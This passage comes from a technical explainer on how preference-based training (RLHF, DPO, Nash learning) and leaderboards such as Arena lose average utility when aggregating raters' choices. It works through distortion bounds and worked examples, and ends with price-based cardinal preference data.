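with the same $\beta$ for everyone. This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty. It measures how closely choices follow utilities, so it corresponds to $1/\tau$ in the previous section. At $\beta = 1$, a rater who values one response at 1 and another at 0 still picks the worthless one 27% of the time. At $\beta = 5$, this falls to 0.7%.

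The shared $\beta$ puts all raters' utilities in a common unit by treating two raters who choose with equal consistency as having the same amount at stake. So a rater who makes more errors than others, like the hurried Ben in the previous section, will get too little weight. The limits of 0 and 1 cap how much anyone can lose, which rules out the unlimited harm in the opening example.

Distortion is a ratio, so it also depends on the zero point. If two responses have average utilities of 0.2 and 0.1, the ratio between them is 2. Adding 1 to everyone's utilities changes the averages to 1.2 and 1.1, and the ratio to 1.09. Unit comparability is enough to say which response is better on average, but not how many times better it is.

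Voting theorists introduced distortion in 2006 for elections in which people rank options without error. A ranking records a strong preference and a near tie in the same way, so the Borda count has infinite distortion in that setting, and even the best randomized rules do worse as the number of options grows. Dai and Fleisig suggested in 2024 that researchers adapt the idea to RLHF. In Gölz and colleagues' version, randomness in people's choices reduces distortion, because votes split on near ties but are consistent when preferences are strong.

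### A loss that no method can avoid

Some loss remains even with unlimited labels. If each rater judges only one pair, and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

This is about 1.08 at $\beta = 1$ and 2.53 at $\beta = 5$.

Suppose $\beta = 5$ and a prompt has many possible responses. About 19.9% of raters value one response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80.1% value that response at 0 and every other response at 0.1.

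When a rater compares the special response with an ordinary one, a member of the minority picks the special response 99.3% of the time, and a member of the majority picks it 37.8% of the time. The pooled share is

$$0.199 \times 0.993 + 0.801 \times 0.378 = 0.50$$

Everyone is indifferent between any two ordinary responses, so those comparisons also split evenly. Every pair is therefore tied, and no one can tell from the labels which response is special. But its average utility is 0.199, about 2.5 times the 0.080 of each other response.

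A method whose data contain only ties can do no better than guess. With ten responses, guessing finds the special one a tenth of the time and yields an average utility of 0.092, so the best achievable average is 2.2 times as high. As the number of responses grows, guessing finds the special one less often and the ratio approaches 2.5. Weakening the majority's preference further, and shrinking the minority to match, brings the ratio to the bound of 2.53.

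The loss comes from the curve that turns utilities into votes. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves a rater's choice probability only four times as far from 50%, by 49 percentage points compared with the majority's 12. The factor of 2.5 is ten divided by four. If the curve were a straight line, vote shares would determine average utilities exactly. At $\beta = 1$ the curve is nearly straight over the relevant range, so the unavoidable loss is only 8%.

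Wang and colleagues' earlier impossibility result concerned developers who don't know the error formula. Here, even a developer who knows the formula and the value of $\beta$ can't find the best response, because the data pools labels from raters with different utilities.

Gölz and colleagues consider the size of the loss tolerable. If raters pick a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. That is a worst case, and most populations would presumably not produce such an exact tie. But a method that achieved the bound could still lose more than half of the available average utility.

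### Why RLHF can do worse

RLHF and DPO do not achieve the bound. Without a KL limit, they put all probability on the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of this rule grows at least linearly and at most quadratically in $\beta$. By their formulas, it is between about 3.5 and 6.4 at $\beta = 5$.

A KL limit can make matters much worse. Suppose a prompt asks for a dinner recipe, $\beta$ is 5, and the possible responses are a full recipe, a rough sketch of one, and a vegan recipe. Vegans make up 2.5% of raters and value the vegan recipe at 1 and the other two at 0. Everyone else values the full recipe at 1, the sketch at 0.2, and the vegan recipe at 0. On average, the sketch is worth 0.195 and the vegan recipe 0.025.

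Now suppose that almost all responses in the training data are full recipes. The sketch and the vegan recipe are then nearly always compared with a full recipe, and they usually lose. The vegan recipe wins 3.1% of the time, mostly because vegans choose it, and the sketch wins 3.0%. The sketch would win 71% of direct comparisons with the vegan recipe. But if these two kinds of response make up less than 0.5% of the data, such comparisons are too rare to affect the order of the scores, and the reward model ranks the vegan recipe higher.

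This mistake would be harmless if the policy could write full recipes, which have the highest score and the highest average utility. But suppose the starting model writes sketches and vegan recipes about equally often and almost never writes full recipes. Within a modest KL budget, training can shift probability freely between the sketch and the vegan recipe but can hardly raise the probability of a full recipe. The trained policy therefore writes the vegan recipe, and average utility is almost eight times lower than it could have been. Gölz and colleagues show that in examples of this type the loss grows exponentially with $\beta$. With the group sizes in their proof, it is a factor of about 220 at $\beta = 10$.

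The example only works if the starting model almost never writes the responses that are most common in the training data. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues including Haghtalab, shows that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. When RLHF caps extreme reward scores, its distortion is roughly proportional to $\beta B$ over a representative range of penalty weights. $B$ bounds the natural logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the data and its frequency in the starting model, in either direction. If no response is more than 100 times as common in one as in the other, $B$ is 4.6.

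When the compared responses come from the same distribution as the starting model's responses, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. A developer can therefore avoid the worst results by collecting comparisons between the starting model's own responses. Training on a public dataset of other models' responses gives a weaker guarantee.

### Choosing a policy that no other policy beats

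Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which uses a game between two players instead of scoring responses. Each player chooses a policy, both policies respond to the same prompt, and a random rater picks the better response. The method returns an equilibrium policy, which wins at least half the time on average, whatever policy the opponent chooses. If there is a KL limit, both players' policies must stay within it.

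Without the limit, this is a voting rule called maximal lotteries. If one response beats every other by a majority, the rule picks it. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, the rule gives each response a probability of one third. In the recipe example, the players can in effect choose only between the sketch and the vegan recipe. The sketch wins 71% of those comparisons, so Nash learning picks it.

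Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best possible distortion for any population, any starting model, any KL limit and any way of choosing pairs. The proof is short. Let $U(y)$ be the average utility of response $y$. At $\beta = 5$, the shape of the logistic curve guarantees that

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) - 0.5 \;\le\; 1.25\, U(y_1) - 0.493\, U(y_2)$$

The same holds on average when two policies compete. Let $y_1$ come from the Nash policy and $y_2$ from the policy with the highest average utility within the KL limit. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the left side is at least zero. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most about 2.53 times the Nash policy's ($1.25/0.493$). RLHF has no such guarantee, because a reward model can score responses well against common opponents and badly against those that matter for the final policy.

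Even with this guarantee, Nash learning can miss the response with the highest average utility. In the example about summaries, the medium summary beats each of the others, so Nash learning also chooses it. In the example where all pairs are tied, every policy is an equilibrium, including one that never gives the special response.

The guarantee also doesn't protect minorities. If 51% of people value one response at 1 and a second at 0, and 49% have the reverse preference, Nash learning always gives the first response. Average utility is 0.51, the highest possible, but the 49% get zero utility. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies whether one method can keep the loss small for many overlapping groups at once. Learning a separate policy for every combination of groups would require up to $2^K$ policies for $K$ groups, or 1,024 for ten groups, with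 little data for each.

The theorem also covers only one prompt at a time. Gölz and colleagues assume that a policy can be as good as possible on each prompt separately, so a developer can't use their result to weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another.

### Following the majority on purpose

Aouad and colleagues look for an extra assumption that makes it possible to identify from anonymous labels which response is better on average. They assume that raters' utilities are symmetric around the average, so if some raters value a response at 2 above its average, equally many value it at 2 below. Under this assumption, the response that most raters prefer also has the higher average utility.

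Standard reward models can get the order wrong even under this assumption, because the same network parameters have to fit many pairs at once. In a simplified setting, Aouad and colleagues show that the fitted scores reflect a weighted average of raters' utilities. A rater's weight is the average of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the rater picks the first response in a pair. The weight is 0.25 for a rater who is equally likely to pick either response in every pair, and about 0.01 for one who favors one response with 99% probability in every pair. Raters with strong preferences therefore count for less per unit of utility.

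Their method, the sign estimator, changes only the loss function. It finds scores that put the winning response ahead, by any margin, on as many labels as possible, instead of fitting the percentages. This error count is hard to optimize directly, so in practice they use a smooth approximation that becomes steeper during training.

If utility is also a weighted sum of features that the network computes for every prompt and response, the sign estimator recovers average utilities up to one common multiplier. Whitfill and Slocum's uniqueness theorem implies that this would be enough to determine trade-offs between prompts too. But the common scale across prompts comes from the assumption about features, because the loss does not depend on strength of preference.

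Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people. They gave the language model GPT-4o-mini summaries of real people's answers to about 500 survey questions and had it estimate how likely each person would be to prefer one response over the other, across 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then fitted a utility function to each simulated person and treated the average of these functions as the truth.

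With 200,000 training labels, the standard method's estimate was 63 degrees from the true average, and the sign estimator's was 41 degrees from it. (Unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees apart.) The standard method put about 13% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with fewer than 8% for the sign estimator.

The simulated preferences were not exactly symmetric, so the method tolerates some departure from its assumption of symmetry. But in the opening example, where 70% have a weak preference and 30% a strong one, the sign estimator follows the 51.2% majority and makes the same mistake as RLHF. The test also can't show how symmetric real people's preferences are, because a language model produced the choices.

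### Knowing who gave which labels

Shirali and colleagues prove that without some such assumption, anonymous labels can't reveal the order of average utilities. They then ask how much developers could learn by keeping track of raters.

Even two labels from the same person help show how much utilities vary between people. If raters split 50 to 50 on a pair of responses, they may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer each response. If they are all indifferent, a person who judges two similar pairs will agree with their own earlier choice only half the time. If they have strong preferences, they will almost always agree with it.

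Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct DPO. Let $m$ be the average difference in utility between two responses and $V$ the variance of that difference across raters. The share of raters who prefer the first response is approximately

$$\sigma(m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(m)\,V$$

where $\sigma''$ measures how sharply the logistic curve bends. Ordinary DPO leaves out the second term. In a small simulation with three types of rater, DPO favored a compromise that had a lower average utility than the alternatives on either side, and the correction moved the policy toward those better alternatives.

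This is an approximation, and two labels per person are not always enough. In the earlier example where all pairs are tied, suppose a rater's errors on different pairs are independent. A rater who compares the special response with two ordinary ones will then pick it both times with probability 31%, compared with 25% if everyone were indifferent. The linked labels therefore show which response divides people.

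But they would look the same if 19.9% of raters hated the special response and the rest slightly liked it, which would make it the worst response on average. A third label from each person distinguishes the two populations, because the probability that a rater chooses the special response all three times is 23.8% if a minority loves it and 19.3% if a minority hates it.

Shirali and colleagues also consider a much richer dataset, in which one person of every type judges every pair. Suppose there are two types. One values the first response at 1 more than the second, and the other values it at 3 less, so the utility differences add up to $-2$. The chance that both pick the first response is 3.5%, and the chance that both pick the second is 25.6%. The ratio of these chances is $e^{-2}$, and its logarithm is exactly the sum of the two differences. A developer who trains only on unanimous pairs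 can therefore recover average utility.

In this example, however, the developer must discard the 71% of cases in which the two disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss of this kind that yields the optimal policy must ignore every disagreement. They suggest instead training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the scores and relabeling the data with the averages. This uses all the labels, but it requires more training and the developer must know each rater's type.

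They tested training on unanimous labels with the language model Llama-3-8B and three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Training on unanimous labels instead of anonymous ones raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. Real raters' types aren't known, and all these methods still assume that every rater's errors are the same size.

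### One ranking from many users and prompts

Leaderboards pool preferences in a similar way. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, a user submits a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then fits one Bradley-Terry score to each model. Gölz and colleagues apply their theorems to this setting by treating the models as the responses and each vote as coming from a random user with a random prompt. They call a model's average utility across users and prompts its usability. In the worst case at $\beta = 5$, some other model has at least 3.5 times the usability of the top-ranked one.

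The mix of prompts determines how much weight each kind of prompt gets in the ranking. Suppose model A wins 70% of votes on coding prompts and model B wins 60% on writing prompts. If more than a third of the votes concern coding, A ranks higher, and otherwise B does. A vote on a hospital scheduling program counts as much as a vote on a limerick. In a plain pooled fit, a user who votes a hundred times has a hundred times the influence of a user who votes once. Since users bring their own prompts, a change in who visits the site changes the weights on both people and prompts.

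The mix of model pairs also affects rankings, just as the choice of opponents affects a response's Borda count. Gölz and colleagues prove that if the choice of one model in a pair depends on the other, the loss from a Bradley-Terry ranking can be unlimited. They find this worrying because Chatbot Arena showed new and highly ranked models more often. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that, in tests on two sets of crowdsourced votes, Bradley-Terry rankings could be accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models. When comparisons were uneven, Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, gave more consistent results.

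*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) objects that some companies tested models privately and reported scores selectively, and that many models were removed from the leaderboard without notice to their developers. Selective reporting is a different problem from pooling, but removing a model also changes which opponents the remaining models face.

Arena has since become more open. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy updated in April 2026, the site publishes its ranking code and part of its data, and has logged changes to its method since July 2025. The leaderboard lists only models generally available to the public. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduced the published code, shows that the ranking still uses the Bradley-Terry model, extended to account for the context of a vote. The code can also adjust rankings for response style.

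Arena now reports a range of possible ranks for each model, based on the confidence intervals of the scores. This range shows how much the ranking might change with another sample of similar votes, but not how much it would change if users asked about different things or if votes were weighted by what was at stake.

Separate rankings for categories such as coding let readers choose some of the weights. Contrary Research also describes a tool, Prompt-to-Leaderboard, that uses past votes to predict which model people would prefer on a particular prompt. Someone who needs help with code and limericks can look up the best model for each. To pick one model for both, they still have to decide how much a better program is worth compared with a better limerick.

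## One strategy for many prompts

Trade-offs between prompts are hard to avoid when a model can't tell the prompts apart, because the approach that works best for one may be bad for another. Zhao and colleagues ask how well preference labels can guide training in this situation. They assume a single evaluator, so there is no disagreement between raters. The evaluator supplies unlimited labels and, at first, makes no mistakes.

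### Prompts as voters

In their picture, a model has a fixed set of strategies that it acquired in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. One strategy might be to answer directly, and another to check every step. Each strategy produces a response to any prompt. Later training changes only which strategy the model uses where. The model sorts prompts into internal categories and uses one strategy, or a random mixture of strategies, for everything in a category. Training can redraw the categories as well as reassign the strategies, but there are far more prompts than categories. (Even two wordings of one math problem count as different prompts.)

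Zhao and colleagues compare this to an election with several districts. The prompts are the voters, the strategies are the candidates, and the evaluator's ranking of the strategies on a prompt is that prompt's ballot. Training draws the district boundaries and picks a winner in each district. In Gölz and colleagues' work, the voters are instead raters with different preferences.

Suppose a model puts three math problems in one category. A direct calculation solves the first two but fails on the third, and a special trick solves only the third. Careful work with double-checking solves all three but takes longer to read. This fits an example by Zhao and colleagues, who leave two of the utilities open. With one choice of numbers, they are:

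| | Direct calculation | Special trick | Careful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Problem 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Problem 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Total utility | 2 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Borda points | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Careful work has the highest total, although it isn't the best strategy for any of the problems. The Borda count, the voting rule that standard RLHF follows, gives two points for each first place and one for each second place, so direct calculation wins. Nash learning would also select direct calculation, because direct calculation beats each other strategy on two of the three problems.

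The rankings would be the same if careful work were worth only 0.1 on each problem, but its total would then be 0.3, and direct calculation would be the right choice. No algorithm given only the labels can distinguish these two cases, as in the two-prompt proof by Whitfill and Slocum.

If the model could tell the third problem from the others, it could calculate directly on the first two and use the trick on the third, for a total of 3. The labels would be enough to find this solution.

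### A loss that grows with the number of strategies

The main theorem applies to any pretrained model with $m$ strategies and any training algorithm that learns only from rankings. If there are many more prompts than strategies or categories, then for some utility function, the best model that training could have produced has at least $c\sqrt{m}$ times the average utility of the model it did produce, where $c$ is a fixed constant. This ratio is the distortion. The two-prompt proof showed only that an algorithm can pick the wrong model, while this theorem also gives a minimum for the worst-case loss.

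The proof constructs the bad utility function. With 100 strategies, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Divide the prompts into ten groups so that every category contains about equally many prompts from each group, however the model sorts prompts. A random division almost always achieves this for any one way of sorting. With enough prompts, some division achieves it for all possible ways at once.
2. Let the evaluator rank strategy 1 first on every prompt in group 1, strategy 2 first on every prompt in group 2, and so on. The remaining strategies follow in a fixed order.
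3. Give these rankings to the algorithm and look at the model it returns. In each category, the model must use at least one of the ten favorites no more than 10% of the time. Pick one such neglected strategy for each category.
4. Now choose the utilities. On prompts whose favorite is the neglected strategy of their category, make that strategy worth 1 and the others almost nothing. On all other prompts, make every strategy worth about 0.01. The rankings stay the same, so the algorithm would still return the same model.

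About a tenth of the prompts now have high stakes, and the trained model uses the right strategy on at most a tenth of those. Its average utility is at most $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.019$. A model that always used each category's neglected strategy would average $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.109$, or 5.7 times as much. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the same calculation gives a factor of about 51.

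In this construction, the utilities of all strategies on a prompt add up to 1. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) points out that without some such limit, rankings carry little information about total utility. With this limit, $\sqrt{m}$ is the right growth rate for ordinary elections, and according to *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026), a known voting rule never loses more than a constant times $\sqrt{m}$.

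The condition about the number of prompts matters more than it may seem. The general version of the theorem guarantees a loss proportional to $\sqrt{m}$ or to the following expression, whichever is smaller:

$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{n\,(\log F + z)} + z}$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts, $z$ is the number of categories, and $F$ is the number of ways the model could learn to sort prompts. With a million prompts and 10,000 categories, the expression is at most about 9, so strategies beyond the first 80 or so would not raise the guaranteed loss.

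$F$ could also be enormous. A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has enough possible settings for $\log F$ to be nearly 90 billion. In that case the theorem would guarantee a substantial loss only if the model had to handle trillions of different prompts. The true value of $\log F$ is probably much lower, since many settings sort prompts in the same way, but nobody has measured it for a real model.

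The theorem also describes the worst case, and typical losses depend on how the stakes are spread. *Beyond the worst case* (Caragiannis and Fehrs, 2023) studies elections in which each voter's value for each option is random. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, even picking an option at random achieves at least half of the best possible total on average. But if almost all values are 0 and very few are 1, every voting rule falls short of the best possible total by a factor proportional to the number of options. Rankings are therefore least useful when a few prompts account for nearly all the value.

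### Noise that reveals only ratios

The positive result by Wang and colleagues about learning from raters' mistakes requires the probability of a choice to depend on the difference between two utilities, as it does in the usual exponential form of the Bradley-Terry model. Zhao and colleagues consider a linear form instead, in which choice probabilities are proportional to utilities:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{u(x,y_1)}{u(x,y_1)+u(x,y_2)}$$

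Suppose two responses to one prompt are worth 0.9 and 0.1, and two responses to another are worth 0.009 and 0.001. Under the linear form, the better response wins 90% of the time on both prompts, even though the stakes are a hundred times higher on the first. Under the exponential form, it wins 69% of the time on the first prompt and 50.2% on the second, so the labels reflect the difference in stakes.

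The linear form is the exponential form with the logarithm of utility as the score. Labels determine the scores for each prompt only up to an added constant. Under the exponential form, this leaves the zero point of each prompt's utilities unknown, which doesn't affect the choice between models. Adding a constant to the logarithm of utility multiplies the utility itself, so the linear form leaves each prompt's unit unknown, and the choice between models depends on that unit.

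Zhao and colleagues prove that under the linear form, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to $m$ instead of $\sqrt{m}$, even though the algorithm now receives more information than a ranking. The loss can be larger because the second theorem no longer requires the utilities on each prompt to add up to 1. In the first construction, the low-stakes prompts contributed 0.01 each to both models' averages, which limited the ratio between those averages. Without that requirement, those prompts can contribute almost nothing. With 100 strategies and 100 groups, the trained model then averages about $0.01 \times 0.01$ and the best model about 0.01, a factor of 100.

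In the worst case, labels of this kind are hardly better than no labels. Without labels, a model that picked one of the 100 strategies at random would use the best one 1% of the time on every prompt, so it could never lose more than a factor of 100 either.

### Asking for a few numbers

As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues propose collecting a small amount of cardinal data alongside the rankings. They rely on *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019), which shows that asking each voter on the order of $(\log m)^2$ questions reduces the loss to a constant factor. For a language model, that number applies to each prompt, so the total also grows with the number of prompts.

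The method, called Acceptable Range Voting, begins by asking what a voter's favorite option is worth. It then goes down the voter's ranking to find the last option worth at least a certain fraction of the favorite, and repeats this for smaller and smaller fractions. Each question halves the part of the ranking that remains to be searched. The method rounds the value of every option down to the nearest of these fractions, counts the lowest options as zero, adds up the results over all voters and picks the option with the highest total. With $k$ fractions, the loss is at most

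$$2\,m^{1/(k+1)}$$

If there are 1,024 strategies, one search takes ten questions. With one fraction, the method needs 11 questions per prompt and loses at most a factor of 64. With ten fractions, it needs about 101 questions and loses at most a factor of 3.8. Ranking all 1,024 strategies through pairwise comparisons can take nearly 9,000 labels per prompt. When there are few strategies, the method can take more questions than asking for every value. With 16 strategies and four fractions, it can take 17 questions instead of 16.

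The proof also covers a model that sorts prompts into categories, because such a model can always use the same strategy for every category. The loss is still at most a constant if each answer is only within a constant factor of the truth. But Caragiannis and Fehrs proved that a method that doesn't randomize needs at least on the order of $\log m$ questions per voter to keep the worst-case loss constant, so the number of questions must grow with $m$. They also found a method that needs only one question per voter to keep the average loss constant when every value is randomly either 0 or 1.

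All of these questions require answers on a common scale. If an evaluator gives a "10" to the best response to a medical prompt and to the best response to a request for a poem, simply because each is the best available, the answers don't help compare the two prompts. Amanatidis and colleagues also consider an easier kind of question, such as whether one option is at least three times as good as another. These questions are enough if each voter's utilities add up to 1. Without such an assumption, the answers give only ratios within a prompt and leave each prompt's unit unknown, as does the linear form of the Bradley-Terry model.

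Zhao and colleagues also suggest telling raters to mark a tie unless one response is significantly better. In the example with three math problems, suppose differences of 0.2 or less count as ties and tied strategies share their points. Careful work then ties for first on every problem and gets 4.5 Borda points, compared with 3 for direct calculation and 1.5 for the trick. This works because raters now mark a tie when little is at stake. Zhao and colleagues expect the change to help only with a narrow set of problems, such as those where a response either succeeds or fails. The threshold also has to mean the same thing on every prompt.

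### Do raters penalize double-checking?

Zhao and colleagues think careful work loses out in real training much as it does in the example, and that this explains why RLHF has done less for reasoning than reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A program that scores every correct answer as 1 and every wrong one as 0 puts all problems on a common scale, because it treats them as equally important.

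Their test case is backtracking, in which a model goes back to check or redo a step in its reasoning. Most backtracking by DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, did not correct any error. That finding comes from only ten questions, but it suggests that the model backtracks as a general precaution and can't tell when it needs to.

To see how raters judge this habit, they took questions from two benchmarks, MATH and LiveBench. (The main text gives 50 questions in total, and the appendix gives 50 from each.) Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote ten responses to each question. After discarding wrong answers, they paired a response that contained backtracking with one that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro acted as the rater. It received either long instructions modeled on those for InstructGPT's raters or a short request to choose the better solution.

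The table shows how often the simulated rater preferred the response without backtracking:

| Version of the test | LiveBench, long instructions | LiveBench, short instructions | MATH, long instructions | MATH, short instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest response without backtracking against longest with it | 52% | 70% | 78% | 94% |
| Shortest response of each kind | 56% | 70% | 72% | 78% |
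| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as the rater | 74% | 78% | 72% | 78% |

Responses without backtracking won in every version, and the narrowest result was 52% to 41%. The samples may have been small, since many questions probably lacked a correct response of each kind. All the percentages would be consistent with only 27 pairs from LiveBench and 18 from MATH. If so, the 56% would be 15 of 27 pairs, which could easily be chance, while the 94% would be 17 of 18.

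The original test also favored brevity by comparing the shortest response of one kind with the longest of the other. The second version reduced this problem, although the responses with backtracking may still have been longer. The rater's long instructions specified that helpful responses are not "overly long or rambling".

Human raters may judge differently. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a bias toward longer answers among the common errors in preference data, which would favor backtracking. The study shows how two models from around the start of 2025 judged other models' work under two sets of instructions. Zhao and colleagues didn't train a model on these judgments, so they didn't observe RLHF suppressing backtracking.

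The study also included only pairs in which both answers were correct. When two solutions are correct, preferring the shorter one is reasonable. Backtracking is useful on problems where it turns a wrong answer into a right one, like the third problem in the example, and the study excluded these problems.

Suppose that double-checking makes responses worse by 0.1 on 90% of problems and better by 1 on the other 10%. The average gain of 0.1 slightly exceeds the average loss of 0.09, so the model should double-check, even though nine out of ten accurate labels would mark the double-checked response as worse. If double-checking helped on only 5% of problems, following the majority of labels would lead to the right strategy. The study doesn't measure how often backtracking corrects an answer or how much the extra length inconveniences the reader.

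### Does training only redirect existing abilities?

The theorems assume that training after pretraining adds no new strategies. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) calls this assumption contested. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so it is only indirectly relevant to training with human preferences.

Some evidence supports the assumption. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reviews studies in which a trained model solved more problems than the original model on the first attempt, but the original often caught up when allowed many attempts. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built hybrids in which the original model wrote the text and signals from the trained model determined when to push it toward a certain kind of reasoning step, such as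 checking a result. The hybrids closed about 76% of the performance gap for models trained by reinforcement learning but only 11% for models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, which suggests that imitation adds abilities the original model lacked.

Zhao and colleagues describe a model that selects a strategy once, based on the prompt, whereas Venhoff and colleagues' hybrids could change their approach mid-response. A model that can change its approach after a few steps may distinguish between problems that looked alike at first, which would reduce the need for one strategy to serve them all.

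Other experiments contradict the assumption, at least in its strict form. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports on a small model that produced a target behavior about 0.5% of the time. Rewarding only complete success did not help, but rewarding partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites work in which long training runs with periodic resets produced strategies absent from the original model.

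The results may depend on the task. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve in 128 attempts only when pretraining had covered the task lightly and the practice problems were neither too easy nor too hard. Qu adds that a model may have mastered every step of a solution without ever putting the steps together. In Qu's experiments with three small models, reinforcement learning could fail in such cases, but it succeeded after a modest number of worked examples had taught the models to produce some complete solutions. Training may therefore assemble some strategies for the first time from parts the model already has, rather than only choosing from a fixed list.

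The argument about preference labels doesn't depend much on this assumption. If training can add strategies, the election has more candidates, but rankings still don't show which one has the highest total utility in a category of mixed prompts. The argument depends more on the assumption that models can't sort prompts into categories where one strategy is best for every prompt, because noiseless rankings would then be enough to identify that strategy.

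## Asking raters what a better answer is worth in money

To weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another, a developer needs to measure both on the same scale. Whitfill and Slocum propose using dollars. If a rater would pay $5 for one better response and $1 for another, the first improvement matters five times as much, even if the prompts are unrelated. Grades from 1 to 5 don't support that inference, because a 5 isn't necessarily worth five times as much as a 1. To test the idea, Whitfill and Slocum collected a dataset of such prices, called CardinalPrefs, and trained models on it.

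### Five raters and 25,000 prices

A rater saw a prompt and two responses, put the better response on top and typed in the most they would be happy to spend to get it instead of the worse one. According to the instructions, at any higher price the rater would rather keep the money and take the worse response.

The pairs came from Chatbot Arena and from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless assistants. Five raters, some of them undergraduates and some freelancers with labeling experience, priced more than 25,000 pairs, or about 5,000 each. They earned roughly $15 an hour and reported that naming a price made each judgment take 6 to 10% longer. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore get only 6 to 9% fewer labels, and each would include a price.

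Besides asking raters for values in money, Whitfill and Slocum tried setting the value of one reference improvement to 1 and asking for all other values relative to it. They pooled both kinds of answer in the dataset to get a larger sample.

They print two examples, drawn at random from the high and low values. In the low one, valued at 0.13, both responses explain what a nuclear family is, and the preferred one is a little more formal and informative. In the high one, valued at 6.34, the prompt asks about common data structures. The preferred response lists several, and the rejected one is just "#NAME?". Spreadsheets show this error when they can't read a formula, so the rejected response was probably a corrupted entry that no model wrote. If so, the rater was right to value the other response highly, but some of the dataset's other high values may also come from corrupted text.

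On a small set of pairs that several raters labeled, the raters agreed about 67% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum don't define agreement, but it presumably means favoring the same response. If all raters share one ranking and make independent mistakes, 67% agreement implies that each is right about 79% of the time. Agreement of 67% is not unusual. InstructGPT's raters agreed 73% of the time, and even one person's judgments can change. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their judgments after three days and favored the same response as before in 68% of 75 comparisons.

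The method relies on raters who favor the same response also naming similar prices, and none of these figures measures whether they would. The raters also earned bonuses for agreeing with one another, so they had a reason to guess a typical answer instead of reporting their own.

### Training on prices

The standard method fits scores that make the raters' choices probable. Whitfill and Slocum instead fit scores whose differences match the prices:

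$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sum_i \big(r(x_i,y_i') - r(x_i,y_i) - w_i\big)^2$$

Here $w_i$ is the price a rater put on getting response $y_i'$ instead of $y_i$ to prompt $x_i$. It is negative if $y_i'$ is the worse response. If several raters price the same pair, the best-fitting gap is the average of their prices. In the earlier example in which 70% of raters slightly prefer response A and 30% strongly prefer B, prices of $1 and $10 would average to $2.30 in favor of B, while a vote would favor A. (This average is only meaningful if a dollar means the same for both groups.)

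The developer then trains the policy to maximize the average score, as in RLHF. Whitfill and Slocum prove that this procedure finds the best available model for any developer whose preferences satisfy the paper's assumptions. The theorem requires prices for every pair of responses to every prompt, and it requires utility to be linear in money, meaning that an extra dollar is worth the same however much one has already spent.

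The proof assumes that utility is linear in money, so the most a person would pay to move from one response to another equals the difference in their utility between the two, measured in dollars. With complete data, the fitted scores reproduce all these differences, leaving only one unknown constant per prompt. By the uniqueness theorem, those constants don't affect which model is best.

Linearity is plausible for small sums but not for large ones. Someone who would pay $5 for each of a thousand improvements might refuse to pay $5,000 for all of them. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that future studies could have raters divide a fixed budget, which would force them to weigh improvements against each other.

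A rater puts a price on one response on one occasion, which doesn't reflect how often users send that prompt. The developer therefore also has to train on a representative sample of prompts, so that common ones get enough weight.

A second method, cardinal DPO, skips the reward model. For each pair, it minimizes

$$\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - w\right)^2$$

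Cardinal DPO initially weights each pair in proportion to its price, so if a spelling fix is worth 10 cents and a correct dose $10, the dose gets a hundred times the initial weight. Training stops widening the gap between the two answers' scores once it matches the price. Ordinary DPO gives every pair the same initial weight, and its loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

Cardinal DPO leads to the same policy as the two-step method only under the conditions that Rafailov and colleagues set out for ordinary DPO. One of these conditions is that the policy can assign any probabilities to answers, so the equivalence doesn't extend to trade-offs that arise because prompts share parameters. All three of Whitfill and Slocum's experiments use cardinal DPO.

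### Choosing between models that differ on three prompts

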